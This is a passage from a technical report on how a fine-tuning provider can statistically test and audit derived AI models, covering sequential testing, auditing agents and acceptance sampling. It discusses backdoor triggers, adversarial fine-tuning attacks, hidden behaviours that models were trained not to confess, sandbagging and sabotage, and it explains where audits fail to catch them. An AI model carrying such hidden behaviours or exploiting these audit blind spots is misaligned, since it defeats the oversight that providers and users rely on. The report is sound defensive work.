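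Bayesian stopping also lets the provider check results after every answer, but its guarantee depends on a prior, the provider's initial judgment of how likely each possible rate is. The provider updates this judgment with each answer. If the prior treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely, 298 harmless answers in a row give a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%, which is almost the same requirement as the zero-failure rule. With a prior based on earlier models that were mostly safe, the provider would need fewer prompts, but that prior would be badly wrong for a customer who set out to make a harmful model. It could then lead to a wrong conclusion, whereas poorly chosen stakes in an e-process only waste prompts.

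*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, the UK AI Security Institute's public tool for Bayesian stopping. The tool ends testing once the range that probably contains the model's score is narrow enough. In nine trial settings, it would have cut between 57% and 97% of the testing and changed the scores by an average of 0.6 percentage points. The full tests asked each model about 200 questions ten times each, so there was a lot to cut. Pilditch expects smaller savings from tests with fewer questions or repeats.

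Safety tests are difficult for this approach because most sound models have failure rates near zero. If a model hasn't yet given a harmful answer, its rate can look precisely measured long before the test could have found a rare failure. So when the measured rate is below 1%, optstop treats the range as five times wider than it is. None of the nine settings had a rate low enough to trigger this rule, but Pilditch tested it separately. In another simulation, ranges that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. An e-process is better for a provider that has to state an error rate for its pass decisions.

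### What early stopping has saved so far

The savings in recent experiments depend on which part of testing is expensive, and for some tests it is human labeling. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, study how to compare two versions of a model, which a relative limit also requires. In their method, SOLD, an AI judge predicts which version answered each question correctly. SOLD then collects human labels one at a time and uses e-processes to decide whether the new version is better, worse or about the same. Random sampling without the judge needed, on average, 5.4 times as many labels as SOLD on MMLU-Pro, a large set of multiple-choice questions, and 2.4 times as many on a set of general-knowledge questions. SOLD made no wrong decisions on either set.

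These savings may not carry over to safety tests. SOLD's judge for the general-knowledge questions agreed with human markers on 95% of answers, while the pairs of safety judges that Han and Takahashi compared agreed with each other on at most 54%. SOLD reduces labeling but not computing, because both versions must answer every question in the pool before labeling starts.

A common way to reduce the number of labels needed is to label mostly the answers about which the judge is least certain. In the same experiments, a method of this kind needed up to 14 times as many labels as SOLD on MMLU-Pro. It rarely checked answers about which the judge was confident, so a single confident mistake would have counted for a great deal, and the method could place only small bets. A safety judge can also be confidently wrong, so a provider should have people check some of the answers that the judge is sure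 are harmless.

Where running the test is the main cost, the provider can reduce it by choosing prompts carefully. *CELEUS* (2026) combines an e-process with rough predictions for unused questions, and it reached a set precision with 54% to 62% fewer questions than earlier methods. A provider that gives every derived model the same prompts could also use past results to predict which prompts will be most informative. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tried this on synthetic data, assuming that a model's answers to different questions are independent. Choosing questions at random often did about as well as more elaborate rules, and sometimes better, so it is a sensible way for a provider to start.

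*Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten evaluations, notes that the savings from early stopping depend on difficulty. For a provider, the difficult models are those close to the limit. Early stopping would therefore save much less on a fleet with many borderline models than on a fleet of mostly very safe ones.

### The limits of random prompts

All of these guarantees are for prompts drawn at random from a stated distribution. Most safety benchmarks are fixed lists that researchers wrote or collected, so the guarantees may not apply in practice.

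If a provider runs a fixed list of prompts in random order and stops early, an e-process can still give a valid conclusion about the whole list. *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (2026) did this with groups of up to 2,627 sentence-completion questions, using the first 161 in each group. But the conclusion covers only the list, and shuffling doesn't help a provider that has run all 330 prompts of a benchmark.

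To draw conclusions about prompts beyond the list, the provider has to treat the list as a sample from a larger population. *CELEUS* adds a separate margin for this, √(ln(2/a)/(2N)), where N is the size of the list and a is the error probability allotted to the margin. With a at 2.5%, the margin is 8 percentage points for 330 prompts and 1.5 points for 10,000. Testing more of the list doesn't shrink it. For rates near zero, the margin is much looser than the zero-failure bound of 0.9%. Both the margin and the bound are valid only if the prompts on the list are independent random draws from the larger population.

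Test prompts usually aren't independent, because test writers often write a family of prompts that are versions of one request. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of prompts by a "design effect", 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between answers within a family. Kaur gives the example of families of 10 with a correlation of 0.1, which have a design effect of 1.9. By this approximation, 330 prompts would count as about 174, and the upper bound on the failure rate after a run with no failures would rise from 0.9% to 1.7%. Repeating a prompt doesn't add an independent one either. For Claude 2, Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, so its 1,640 answers came from only 328 different prompts.

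A provider can fix both of these problems by writing a program that picks a harmful topic, a style of request and a disguise at random, generating new prompts for each test, and stating its bound for prompts from that program. Those prompts may still not resemble what people will send to the model. Kaur compared two well-known safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary users, so the benchmarks may be closer to real attacks.

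Another option is to draw the prompts from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took random ChatGPT conversations with an older model and had a new model write the next reply. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. When the rate of some kind of misbehavior changed by at least half, their method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a test made of prompts that had caused trouble before. Its estimates of the actual rates were less reliable. One kind of misbehavior was 21 times as common as predicted. Across all categories, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better on average than assuming that nothing would change.

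A new derived model has no traffic of its own, so to apply this method the provider would have to use conversations from the customer's previous model or from similar customers, if its privacy terms allow that. Williams and colleagues left out traffic from businesses and developers, so their results don't show how well the method works for specialized models. They still recommend stress tests for rare, severe failures.

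Random sampling can't reliably detect hidden triggers. If a model turns harmful only when a prompt contains a feature found in one prompt per million, a 299-prompt test has a 0.03% chance of including such a prompt. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 3 million prompts. If the trigger is a secret phrase, no realistic sample of ordinary prompts will contain it.

### What directed searches add

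A tester who suspects a weakness will switch from random prompts to an adaptive search, choosing each prompt based on earlier answers and concentrating on whatever seems to be failing. This can find a fault with far fewer prompts, but it doesn't measure the average harmful-response rate, because the tester deliberately chooses difficult prompts.

In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) use such a search to test the claim that a system performs acceptably on every group of inputs that makes up at least 5% of the total. If the claim is true, betting against any such group is not profitable on average, so the tester can choose groups freely and the e-process keeps its error guarantee. In their simulations, a tester who already knew the weak area could disprove the claim with 15 to 25 examples. They also tried the method on a system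 that extracts social information from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall but only 58% of the time in its worst category, and the search came to concentrate on the weak categories.

A search that finds no failures is much harder to interpret. In the same experiments, faulty systems often passed when the search strategy was poor. These passes were statistically correct for the particular search used, but they provided little evidence that the systems worked properly. The 5% minimum also excludes rare triggers, so the guarantee doesn't cover the failures that most need a directed search.

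A tester who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last answer, has run one trial, not 100, as Kaur points out. The strength of the evidence from a clean result depends on how often the same search would succeed against a bad model and against a good one, not on the number of prompts. In Kaur's illustration, a search succeeds against 90% of bad models and appears to succeed against 10% of good ones, so a clean result multiplies the odds that the model is good by 9. Getting the same evidence from random prompts would take about 4,400 clean answers if a bad model failed on one prompt in 1,000 and a good model on half as many. If the search also appeared to succeed against 85% of good models, a clean result would multiply the odds by only 1.5.

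A provider can measure the first of these figures by running the search on models with faults it has planted, and the second by running it on models it has good reason to trust. It should also keep prompts from directed searches out of the random sample, because they would make the measured rate depend on where the tester chose to look.

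## Deep audits by AI agents, and what a positive result means

A screen gives every model much the same prompts, so it tends to miss faults that appear only under conditions the customer chose. A deep audit starts from the customer's training data, which often contains clues to those conditions. Expert human auditors are scarce, differ in skill, and can't audit the same model twice without remembering the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gives these as reasons to use AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps with software tools. A provider can run an agent on the same model many times, starting afresh each time, and so measure how often the agent is wrong.

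### How an agent examines a fine-tuning job

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The agent has access to the training data, the base model and the derived model. It can read some training examples, form a hypothesis about what they might teach, and then ask both models the same questions. Comparing the answers helps it distinguish changes that fine-tuning made from faults the base model already had. It ends each audit with a risk score from 0 to 10.

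The agent can also have a cheaper model summarize the whole data set in batches, run code, and run the HEx-PHI prompts, either as written or adapted to its hypothesis. It chooses the order itself and typically finishes in 20 to 24 steps. In one audit, the derived model gave harmful answers to 0.67% of prompts under ordinary conditions, but to 31% after the agent adapted the test to a pattern in the training data. A screen that used only ordinary prompts would probably have passed that model.

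### Detection rates for different tools

Egler and colleagues tested the agent on 13 models that they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. Eight reproduced attacks from earlier research: two prompt-based jailbreaks, two cipher attacks, a hidden trigger, a small amount of harmful data mixed into a large harmless set, emergent misalignment (narrow training makes a model behave badly in general), and subliminal learning (a model picks up traits from data that show no sign of them). All eight passed OpenAI's own checks, so they represent cases that a screen misses. The other five models were trained on benign data: two general-purpose sets, protein biology, the Kashmiri language, and insecure code written for teaching.

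The agent audited every model 20 times with each of nine sets of tools, which gave 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of benign ones per set. A provider would choose a cutoff and flag any model that scores at or above it. With all the tools and a cutoff of 9, the agent flagged the model in 90 of the 160 audits of harmful models (56.2%) and in one of the 100 audits of benign models. The table gives the detection rate at three false positive rates.

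| Tools | No false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard HEx-PHI test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Questions to both models only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Training data, questions, standard test | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Training data, questions, adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
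| Training data, questions, summaries | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| Training data, questions, adapted test, summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All of the above row, plus running code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Ten audits combined (training data and questions) | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

The training data is the most useful single source. Without it, the agent has nothing to guide its questions, and questioning the models found almost nothing. The summaries cover the whole data set, which is how the agent found the small amount of harmful data mixed into a large harmless set. With all its tools, the agent caught every attack at least once, though it caught subliminal learning least often.

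For the last row, ten agents separately audited each model, using only the training data and questions. Another agent then read their assessments, investigated further and gave the final score. With no false positives allowed, this raised detection from 5.6% to 49.4%. A single agent can fixate on a few examples, whereas the final agent can compare ten assessments and check where they disagree.

### How far to trust these rates

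The false positive rate is the less reliable of the two headline figures. If the 100 benign audits were independent, one flag would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 4.7%. But the audits cover only five models, with 20 audits each. Assuming a correlation of 0.2 between audits of the same model, the design-effect formula implies that the 100 audits provide about as much information as 21 independent ones. And if some common type of customer data tends to trigger false positives but is absent from all five models, more audits of those models would not reveal the problem.

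A few benign scores can also change the detection rate a lot. At a 1% false positive rate, adding the ability to run code appears to raise detection from 4.2% to 56.2%. At a 5% false positive rate, detection is almost the same with or without it, so running code probably didn't make the agent 13 times better. Without that ability, at least one benign audit scored as high as any harmful one, so holding false positives to 1% required a cutoff that few harmful models reached. Egler and colleagues also chose the cutoff using the same audits they used to measure the rates, which tends to make detection look better than it is.

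Some of the high scores for benign models were reasonable. The study classifies models as benign by the purpose of their training data, but a provider defines a defect by what the model does. When the agent lightly disguised a request for ways to destroy property, the model trained on Alpaca listed some, while the base model refused. The Alpaca model may well be defective under a strict requirement. The agent's suspicion of the protein model looks more like an error, because the agent mistook the data for false medical information. A skilled auditor can get a harmful answer out of many sound models, so the auditor's instructions need to state the provider's limit for harmful behavior.

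The detection rate depends on which attacks customers use. Egler and colleagues gave eight published attacks equal weight, but a real fleet will contain a different mix, including unpublished attacks. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), five newer models that read only the training data flagged three older attacks in 62% to 100% of cases, but a new one in at most 8%.

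### Newer audits of fine-tuned models

Later studies use different attacks and definitions of success, so their rates aren't directly comparable with 56.2%. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) has the broadest set of clean models, but it tested a fixed procedure instead of an agent. The procedure looks for models trained to insert particular content into their answers on one type of task. It finds the three tasks on which the derived model differs most from its base model, then searches the answers for words or phrases that recur only in the derived model's.

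The procedure named the right task for 56 of 108 altered Llama models, including 45 of the 53 that produced the planted content in at least 60% of answers. In the first of three runs, it flagged one of 30 clean models and one of 48 further clean models, a combined false-positive rate of 2.6% with a 95% upper bound of about 8%. But the procedure needs a list of tasks that includes the affected one. When Sun and colleagues removed that task from the list, it classified 100 of the 108 altered models as clean.

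Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench* with hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained them not to confess. An agent with the best tool identified the behavior in 58.0% of audits. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 59% on the same models, using an adapter that makes a derived model describe what it has learned. On nine models with cipher attacks, the adapter gave a correct description in 57.8% of attempts, with at least one correct description for seven of the nine models. One adapter can serve many models derived from the same base, which suits a provider with a large fleet.

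These success rates have no matching false positive rates. AuditBench contains no sound models, and its agent makes ten guesses about each model, any one of which can count as a success. An agent that has to list ten hidden behaviors will presumably list ten for a sound model too. Some of the misses are also doubtful, because only seven of the 13 AuditBench models checked in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) clearly showed the behavior they were supposed to hide.

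Even a measured false positive rate may not hold for other kinds of benign models. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026) tested a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Its false positive rate was at most 1.5% on benign adapters closely matched to its training data, and up to 89.5% on a type absent from that data. A provider therefore has to measure its own false positive rate, on many benign models that resemble those its customers make, rather than rely on a published one.

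Providers hold the weights of the models they host, so their agents could use internal activity as well as text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes an agent that used internal activity to identify the general aim of fine-tuning in 91% of cases, although broad chat training left little or no trace. But Sheshadri and colleagues' agent did best with tools that used only text.

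Replacing Claude Sonnet 4 with a newer model should help too. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people and AI models do a related task, detecting deliberate sabotage in the records of research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% of the sabotage methods, compared with 17% for people with AI assistance. Weaker models scored near or below the people.

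### What a flag is worth

The detection rate is the chance that a defective model draws a flag. To act on a flag, the provider needs the reverse, the chance that a flagged model is defective, which statisticians call the positive predictive value. It depends on how common defective models are. Let π be the defective fraction, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. Bayes' rule gives

positive predictive value = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

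As an illustration, suppose a provider audits 100,000 models with an agent that has Egler and colleagues' rates, 56.2% and 1%.

| Defective fraction | Defective models flagged | Sound models flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 56 | 999 | 5% |
| 1% | 562 | 990 | 36% |
| 10% | 5,620 | 900 | 86% |

When only 100 of the 100,000 models are defective, about 19 in 20 flags are wrong, because there are 999 sound models for every defective one. The share of correct flags also depends heavily on the false positive rate. If that rate is actually 4.7%, the share falls from 5% to about 1% in the first row and from 36% to 11% in the second.

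A clean audit is weaker evidence than a flag. A flag multiplies the odds that a model is defective by d/f, or about 56, while a clean audit multiplies them by (1 − d)/(1 − f), or 0.44. If 1% of all models are defective, 0.4% of those with a clean audit are defective too. A customer who can resubmit a defective model gets more chances for it to pass.

Blocking every flagged model would be a mistake at these rates. With a defective fraction of 0.1%, the provider would reject about 18 sound models for each defective one. But an auditing agent also records its prompts and the answers it receives, so a reviewer can repeat the prompts on both models. If only the derived model gives a seriously harmful answer, and does so repeatedly, that is much stronger evidence than a score of 9. The provider can also raise the defective fraction among the models it audits by choosing suspicious ones, for instance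 with a scan of their weights like the one in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026).

### From flags to the defective fraction

A provider that audits a random sample of its fleet can't take the share of flagged models as the defective fraction, because some flags are wrong and some defective models draw none. The expected flagged share is q = πd + (1 − π)f, and solving for π gives

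π = (q − f) / (d − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978. It has the same form as the correction for a judge's errors, but here it applies to models instead of answers.

Suppose the agent flags 40 of 2,000 randomly chosen models, or 2%. With d = 56.2% and f = 1%, the estimated defective fraction is 0.01/0.552, or 1.8%, which is about 36 models. This is close to the number flagged only by coincidence, since only about 20 of the 40 flags are correct and the agent missed about 16 defective models.

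The estimate depends heavily on the false positive rate, f. If f were zero, the same 40 flags would imply a defective fraction of 3.6%. If f were 2%, every flag could be false and the estimate would be zero. Above 2%, the formula gives a negative number, which suggests that f is too high for this fleet or that the sample happened to produce few flags. One flag in 100 audits of sound models is too little data to distinguish between these cases. To do so, the provider needs to audit more models that it already knows are sound, rather than more customers' models. By the zero-failure rule, showing that f is below 1% would take audits of 299 different sound models with no flags.

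### Limiting false flags across many models

The more places an inspector looks, the more false alarms it raises. When Sun and colleagues checked all 141 tasks on their list instead of the three most suspicious, they flagged 21 of the 30 clean models instead of one. False alarms also add up when a provider tests thousands of models. A procedure that Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995 limits the false discovery rate, which is the average share of flags that are wrong. The provider can use it without knowing what fraction of the models are defective.

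The provider computes a p-value for each model, the probability that a sound model would look at least as bad. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and chooses a tolerable false discovery rate Q. It then finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is no more than kQ/m, and flags the k models with the smallest p-values.

With 1,000 models and Q = 10%, the threshold is 0.0001 for the smallest p-value, 0.0002 for the second smallest, and so on. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.00003, 0.00018, 0.00026, 0.0007 and 0.0011. The third is below its threshold of 0.0003, but the fourth and fifth are above theirs. If every later p-value is also above its threshold, the provider flags three models. If almost all the models were sound, a fixed cutoff of 0.05 would flag about 50 sound ones. The guarantee holds when the p-values are independent, and under some forms of positive dependence.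 It does not limit how many defective models the procedure misses.

It is difficult to get small enough p-values from audits. A provider can compare a model's risk score with the scores of N sound models. If b of them score at least as high, the p-value is (b + 1)/(N + 1). With 100 sound models, the p-value is always at least 1/101, or about 0.01. In a fleet of 10,000 with Q = 10%, at least 991 models would have to reach that minimum before the procedure flagged any of them. To flag a group of 50, the provider would need scores from about 2,000 sound models. It would also need a finer score than whole numbers from 0 to 10, because models with the same score get the same p-value. Averaging several audits of each model would separate some models with tied scores.

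### What a second audit adds

Suppose the provider audits each flagged model again and acts only if the second audit also flags it. If the two audits are independent, the detection rate falls to 0.562², or 31.6%, and the false positive rate falls to 0.01%. With 100 defective models in 100,000, about 32 defective and 10 sound models would be flagged twice. The share of correct flags would rise from 5% to 76%, but the provider would miss two-thirds of the defective models. If the provider instead audited every model twice and acted on either flag, it would catch 81 of the 100 defective models but also flag nearly 2,000 sound ones.

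In practice, whatever misled the first audit often misleads the second. Sun and colleagues ran their procedure three times on their main set of 30 clean models, and it flagged the same one each time, because fine-tuning had taught that model to repeat the phrase "make sure". If a second audit flags 50% of the sound models that the first one flagged and 80% of the defective ones, a model flagged twice has only an 8% chance of being defective in the example above, not 76%.

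Repeated audits also tend to miss the same behaviors. With basic chat tools, Sheshadri and colleagues' agent identified one hidden behavior in 60 of 64 audits and another in only 17. It missed 40% of the time on average, so if the two behaviors were equally hard to identify, two independent audits would both miss 16% of the time. Accounting for the difference in difficulty raises this to 27%. The study of research sabotage tested each method of sabotage on an average of between four and five human auditors. If each auditor had had an independent 17% chance of fully identifying it, they would together have missed about 42% of the methods, but they missed 58%.

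A second audit adds more if it works differently from the first. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave summaries of conversations from Petri, another automated auditor, to their agent, it found the first behavior in only 37 of 64 audits but the second in 41. If the remaining errors are independent, a pair with one audit of each kind would miss these behaviors about 15% of the time, compared with 27% for two audits with the basic tools. A provider could also vary the underlying model and the instructions. To measure how often false flags repeat, it can audit a large set of trusted models, then re-audit every flagged one.

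## How many models to draw from a fleet

A provider that can run only a few hundred deep audits a month must decide how many models to draw and what to conclude about the rest. Acceptance sampling helps with both decisions if the draw is random. In the examples below, every model has already passed a screen, so a defective model is one with a fault that only a deep audit tests for.

### Accepting or rejecting a lot

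Dodge and Romig's simplest plan accepts a lot if a sample of n models contains no more than c defective ones. If the lot has N models and D of them are defective, the chance of acceptance is

P(accept) = Σ C(D, i) · C(N − D, n − i) / C(N, n), summed over i = 0 to c

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A plot of this chance against the defective fraction, D/N, is the plan's operating characteristic curve.

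One lot might be the 1,000 models that customers made from the same base model in one month. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* has a worked example of a plan for lots of this size, with n = 134 and c = 3. The table gives points on the plan's curve, first for an audit that makes no mistakes and then for one with the 56.2% detection rate and 1% false positive rate that Egler and colleagues measured.

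| Defective models in the lot | Chance of acceptance, perfect audit | Chance of acceptance, audit with errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 95% |
| 10 (1%) | 97% | 85% |
| 20 (2%) | 73% | 69% |
| 30 (3%) | 41% | 52% |
| 40 (4%) | 19% | 37% |
| 50 (5%) | 8% | 25% |

Inspectors usually choose a plan by fixing two points on the curve. The first is the acceptance quality limit (AQL). ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2025), the final draft of the current international standard, defines it as the "worst tolerable quality level". A lot at the AQL should usually pass. The second is the limiting quality, a level so poor that a lot should rarely pass. By convention, the plan may reject 5% of lots at the AQL and accept 10% of lots at the limiting quality. With a perfect audit, this plan meets both targets for an AQL of 1% and a limiting quality of 5%.

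With the imperfect audit, the sampling plan misses both of its error-rate targets. It rejects 15% of lots at the AQL because of false flags, and accepts a quarter of lots at the limiting quality because of missed defects. Changing the acceptance number c can't fix this, because lowering it would reject more good lots and raising it would accept more bad ones. The provider needs a larger sample, or a person to confirm each flag before it counts as a defect.

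An accepted lot can still contain defective models. If 10 of the 1,000 are defective, the sample will include one or two of them on average, and the other eight or nine will stay in service unaudited. Acceptance sampling therefore suits faults that the provider can tolerate in a few models, but is poorly suited to the critical responses that no model should give.

A provider can often reach a decision with fewer audits by sampling in two steps. In the textbook's example of double sampling, the inspector first draws 88 items, accepts the lot if at most one is defective, and rejects it if four or more are. If two or three are defective, the inspector draws another 88 and accepts the lot if at most four of the 176 items are defective. This plan is about as strict as the single sample of 134. For a lot of 1,000 models, it needs an average of 106 audits when 1% are defective and 113 when 5% are.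 The saving nearly disappears at around 3%, where about half of all lots need the second sample. According to the textbook, double sampling is impractical when results take days, as in food testing, but automated audits should be quick enough.

The nearest precedent in AI concerns training data. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, applied acceptance sampling to batches of human-labeled text, and believed they were the first to do so. They found that it could halve the number of labels an expert had to check, compared with the more familiar method of estimating a batch's error rate to a chosen precision.

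They then simulated inspections of two public data sets with known errors, running each plan 1,000 times. One plan was designed to accept data with 2% errors and reject data with 5%. In CoNLL 2003, a data set for finding names in text, 6.4% of sentences had errors, and the plans rejected it almost every time. A single sample required 278 sentences, while a sequential test like Wald's, capped at a maximum length, required 98 on average. In IMDB, a set of movie reviews, the error rate was 2.0%, the acceptable level. The capped sequential test required 155 reviews on average, but without a cap it required 620, about twice as many as the single sample.

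The result is better evidence for the arithmetic than for applying it to a fleet. Klie and colleagues assume that errors are independent and that the expert is always right. Their batches also come from a single project with shared instructions, so the obvious remedy for a bad batch is to retrain the annotators and relabel it. There is no such remedy for a group of models from different customers.

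### Adjusting inspection to past results

Factories rarely keep the same sampling plan indefinitely. During the Second World War, the American military developed a system that makes inspection stricter after bad results and lighter after good ones, and the ISO standard descends from it. *Attribute Sampling Plans* lists the ISO plans for lots of 1,201 to 3,200 items with an AQL of 1.5%. The last two columns of this table show the results of applying the binomial formula to those plans, assuming a perfect audit.

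| Inspection | Sample | Defective items allowed | Accepts a lot that is 1.5% defective | Accepts a lot that is 5% defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 125 | 5 | 99% | 40% |
| Tightened | 125 | 3 | 88% | 12% |
| Reduced | 50 | 3 | 99% | 76% |

Under the traditional rules, inspection starts at the normal level. It becomes tightened if two of any five or fewer consecutive lots fail, and returns to normal once five consecutive lots pass. After a long run of good lots, it becomes reduced. If lots keep failing under tightened inspection, the inspector stops accepting samples as evidence until the producer has fixed the process.

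The rules matter more than any single plan. Normal inspection alone accepts 40% of lots that are 5% defective. Under the rules, a process that stays at 5% defective has only about 12% of its lots accepted in the long run, because it soon fails two lots out of five and then almost never passes five in a row. Reduced inspection accepts three-quarters of such lots, so it is safe only while past results remain a good guide to the next lot.

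ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2022), a related standard for auditors, bases the sample size partly on how much the auditor trusts the organization. For a tolerance of 1% at the standard's lowest confidence level, the first sample is 181 items if the auditor has had no experience or bad experience with the organization, and 120 if there is strong evidence of good performance. For a fine-tuning service, this would mean fewer audits for customers with a good record, which would also give dishonest customers a reason to build a good record.

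Skip-lot sampling accepts some lots without inspection. In the current ISO scheme, a producer can qualify after 10 good lots in a row if it also meets other quality requirements. The inspector then checks two randomly chosen lots out of every five.

Boarnet and Powell (2025), in *Confidence-Based Skip-Lot Sampling*, simulated this kind of plan for American army ammunition. In one version, after six lots in a row had passed, the inspector tested each later lot with a probability of 10% until one failed. When quality was stable and good, this cut testing by 87%, and there were no bad lots to miss. When quality drifted gradually, testing fell by 37% and the share of bad lots accepted rose from 16% to 20%. But when quality varied from lot to lot without a trend, the share of bad lots accepted rose from 30% to 80%. Boarnet and Powell's own method, which updates its estimate of quality after every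 test, accepted 71% to 85% of the bad lots in that case.

If a lot is one customer's new models, its quality could change abruptly when the customer uploads different data. Skipping inspections makes most sense for a customer who retrains the same model every month on similar examples. The provider should resume full inspection when the base model, the training method or the type of data changes, without waiting for a failure.

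### Finding at least one defective model

Sometimes the provider wants to find out whether a fleet has any defective models at all, rather than tolerate a certain number. Inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have a standard formula for this. They check that countries haven't diverted nuclear material from civilian sites, but they can't measure every container.

Suppose d of N items are defective and the inspector draws n at random. Each defective item has a chance of 1 − n/N of staying out of the sample. The chance that all d stay out is close to (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β, the accepted chance of missing them all, and solving for n gives the formula in the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022):

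n = N(1 − β^(1/d)), rounded up

For a fleet of 10,000 models with 100 defective and a 5% chance of missing them all, the formula gives a sample size of 295.1, which rounds up to 296. The exact answer is 294. In *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, Krieger and Burr found that the IAEA's formula is never more than three items too high in cases that matter for safeguards. If only one model is defective, the provider has to draw 9,500, because the chance of drawing a particular model equals the share of the fleet sampled.

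The size of the fleet makes little difference to how many models to draw when the defective fraction stays the same. For finding a 1% infestation with 95% confidence, IPPC's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008), an international standard for inspecting plant shipments for pests, gives sample sizes of 258 for a lot of 1,000, 294 for 10,000 and 298 for 100,000. A fixed percentage, such as "audit 2% of models", is therefore a poor rule. If 10% of a lot is infested, a 2% sample has a 19% chance of finding any infestation in a lot of 100 and a 99.8% chance in a lot of 3,000.

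The IAEA's formula assumes that an inspector who measures a defective item will notice the defect. If an audit detects a defect with probability s, a sample of n models from a fleet of N will miss each defective model with probability 1 − s·n/N, so the sample must be 1/s times as large. At a detection rate of 56.2%, the provider needs about 525 audits instead of 295. It should expect about five false flags and three correct ones from those audits, so it can't assume that the first flagged model is defective.

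If only one of the 10,000 models is defective, auditing every model once gives the provider a 56.2% chance of catching it. The chance of catching at least one defective model reaches 95% only if four or more are defective and the audits miss them independently. If all four use the same trick and the agent can't detect it, the chance could be close to zero.

The IAEA deals with measurement error by dividing the sample among several methods. Quick methods can detect a nearly empty container, while slower, more precise ones are needed to detect a small loss of material. A provider could similarly use its screen to look for models that have lost most of their safeguards, and reserve deep audits for subtler faults.

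A provider also has no obvious way to choose d. The IAEA divides the amount of material needed for a bomb by the average amount in a container to find the smallest number of containers a country would have to falsify. But a single AI model without safeguards may be enough to cause serious harm, which would make d equal to 1.

Even the IAEA's calculation is simplified, because containers hold different amounts. Norman, Krieger and Burr (2017), in *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans*, considered a country that empties as few containers as possible. The number it must empty depends on how much the containers hold, and so does the sample size the inspectors need. Derived models probably differ much more in importance. A simple random sample gives a model that serves a million people the same chance of an audit as a trial that nobody has opened since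 it was made.

### Whether derived models form lots

ISO describes a lot as a quantity produced "under essentially the same conditions" and requires inspectors to treat each producer and each production process separately. IPPC inspectors similarly look for a single commodity in a shipment, with the same origin, grower, packing facility and treatment. The IPPC warns that combining different commodities for convenience may invalidate statistical conclusions.

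A whole fleet fails this test because its models have different owners, training data and purposes. Customers are the producers in this comparison, so a strict reading of ISO would make each customer's models a separate series of lots. Many customers have far too few models for switching rules that depend on runs of five or ten lots.

The provider can still estimate the overall defective fraction of a mixed fleet from a random sample, but the result may not apply to any particular part of the fleet. Suppose 500 of 10,000 models came from a new training method and 100 of those are defective, while all the others are sound. The fleet is 1% defective and would usually pass a plan with an AQL of 1%, even though one in five models from the new method is defective. If the provider had treated those 500 as their own lot, auditing a random 14 of them without error would have had a 95% chance of finding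 at least one defective model.

Experiments by Seth and colleagues give good reason to expect such concentrations. Training on code did far more damage to one Llama model than to one Qwen model. The damage therefore depends on the combination of base model and training data, so the models in a lot should share both where possible. A reasonable lot might be all models made in the same month from one version of a base model, with one training method and one broad type of data.

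Smaller lots are more uniform, but they increase the total number of audits. Finding a 1% defective fraction with 95% confidence takes 294 perfect audits for one lot of 10,000. If the provider splits the fleet into ten lots of 1,000 and wants the same assurance about each, it needs 2,580. With 100 lots of 100 it needs 9,500, almost as many as auditing every model. A few large lots that separate models with very different risks are therefore the most useful.

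Defects may also cluster by customer, since a customer who trains one model on harmful data may well train several. This matters if the provider picks customers at random and audits all of their models, but not if it draws individual models at random from the whole fleet. Auditing by customer would be tempting because an agent could read the shared training data once. Plant inspectors have the same problem when they open a box of fruit and examine every piece, because pests tend to spread within a box.

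The IPPC handles this with the beta-binomial distribution, which lets the defective fraction vary from group to group. Let f be the average defective fraction, k the number of models in each group and θ a measure of clustering. The chance that a group contains no defective models is the product

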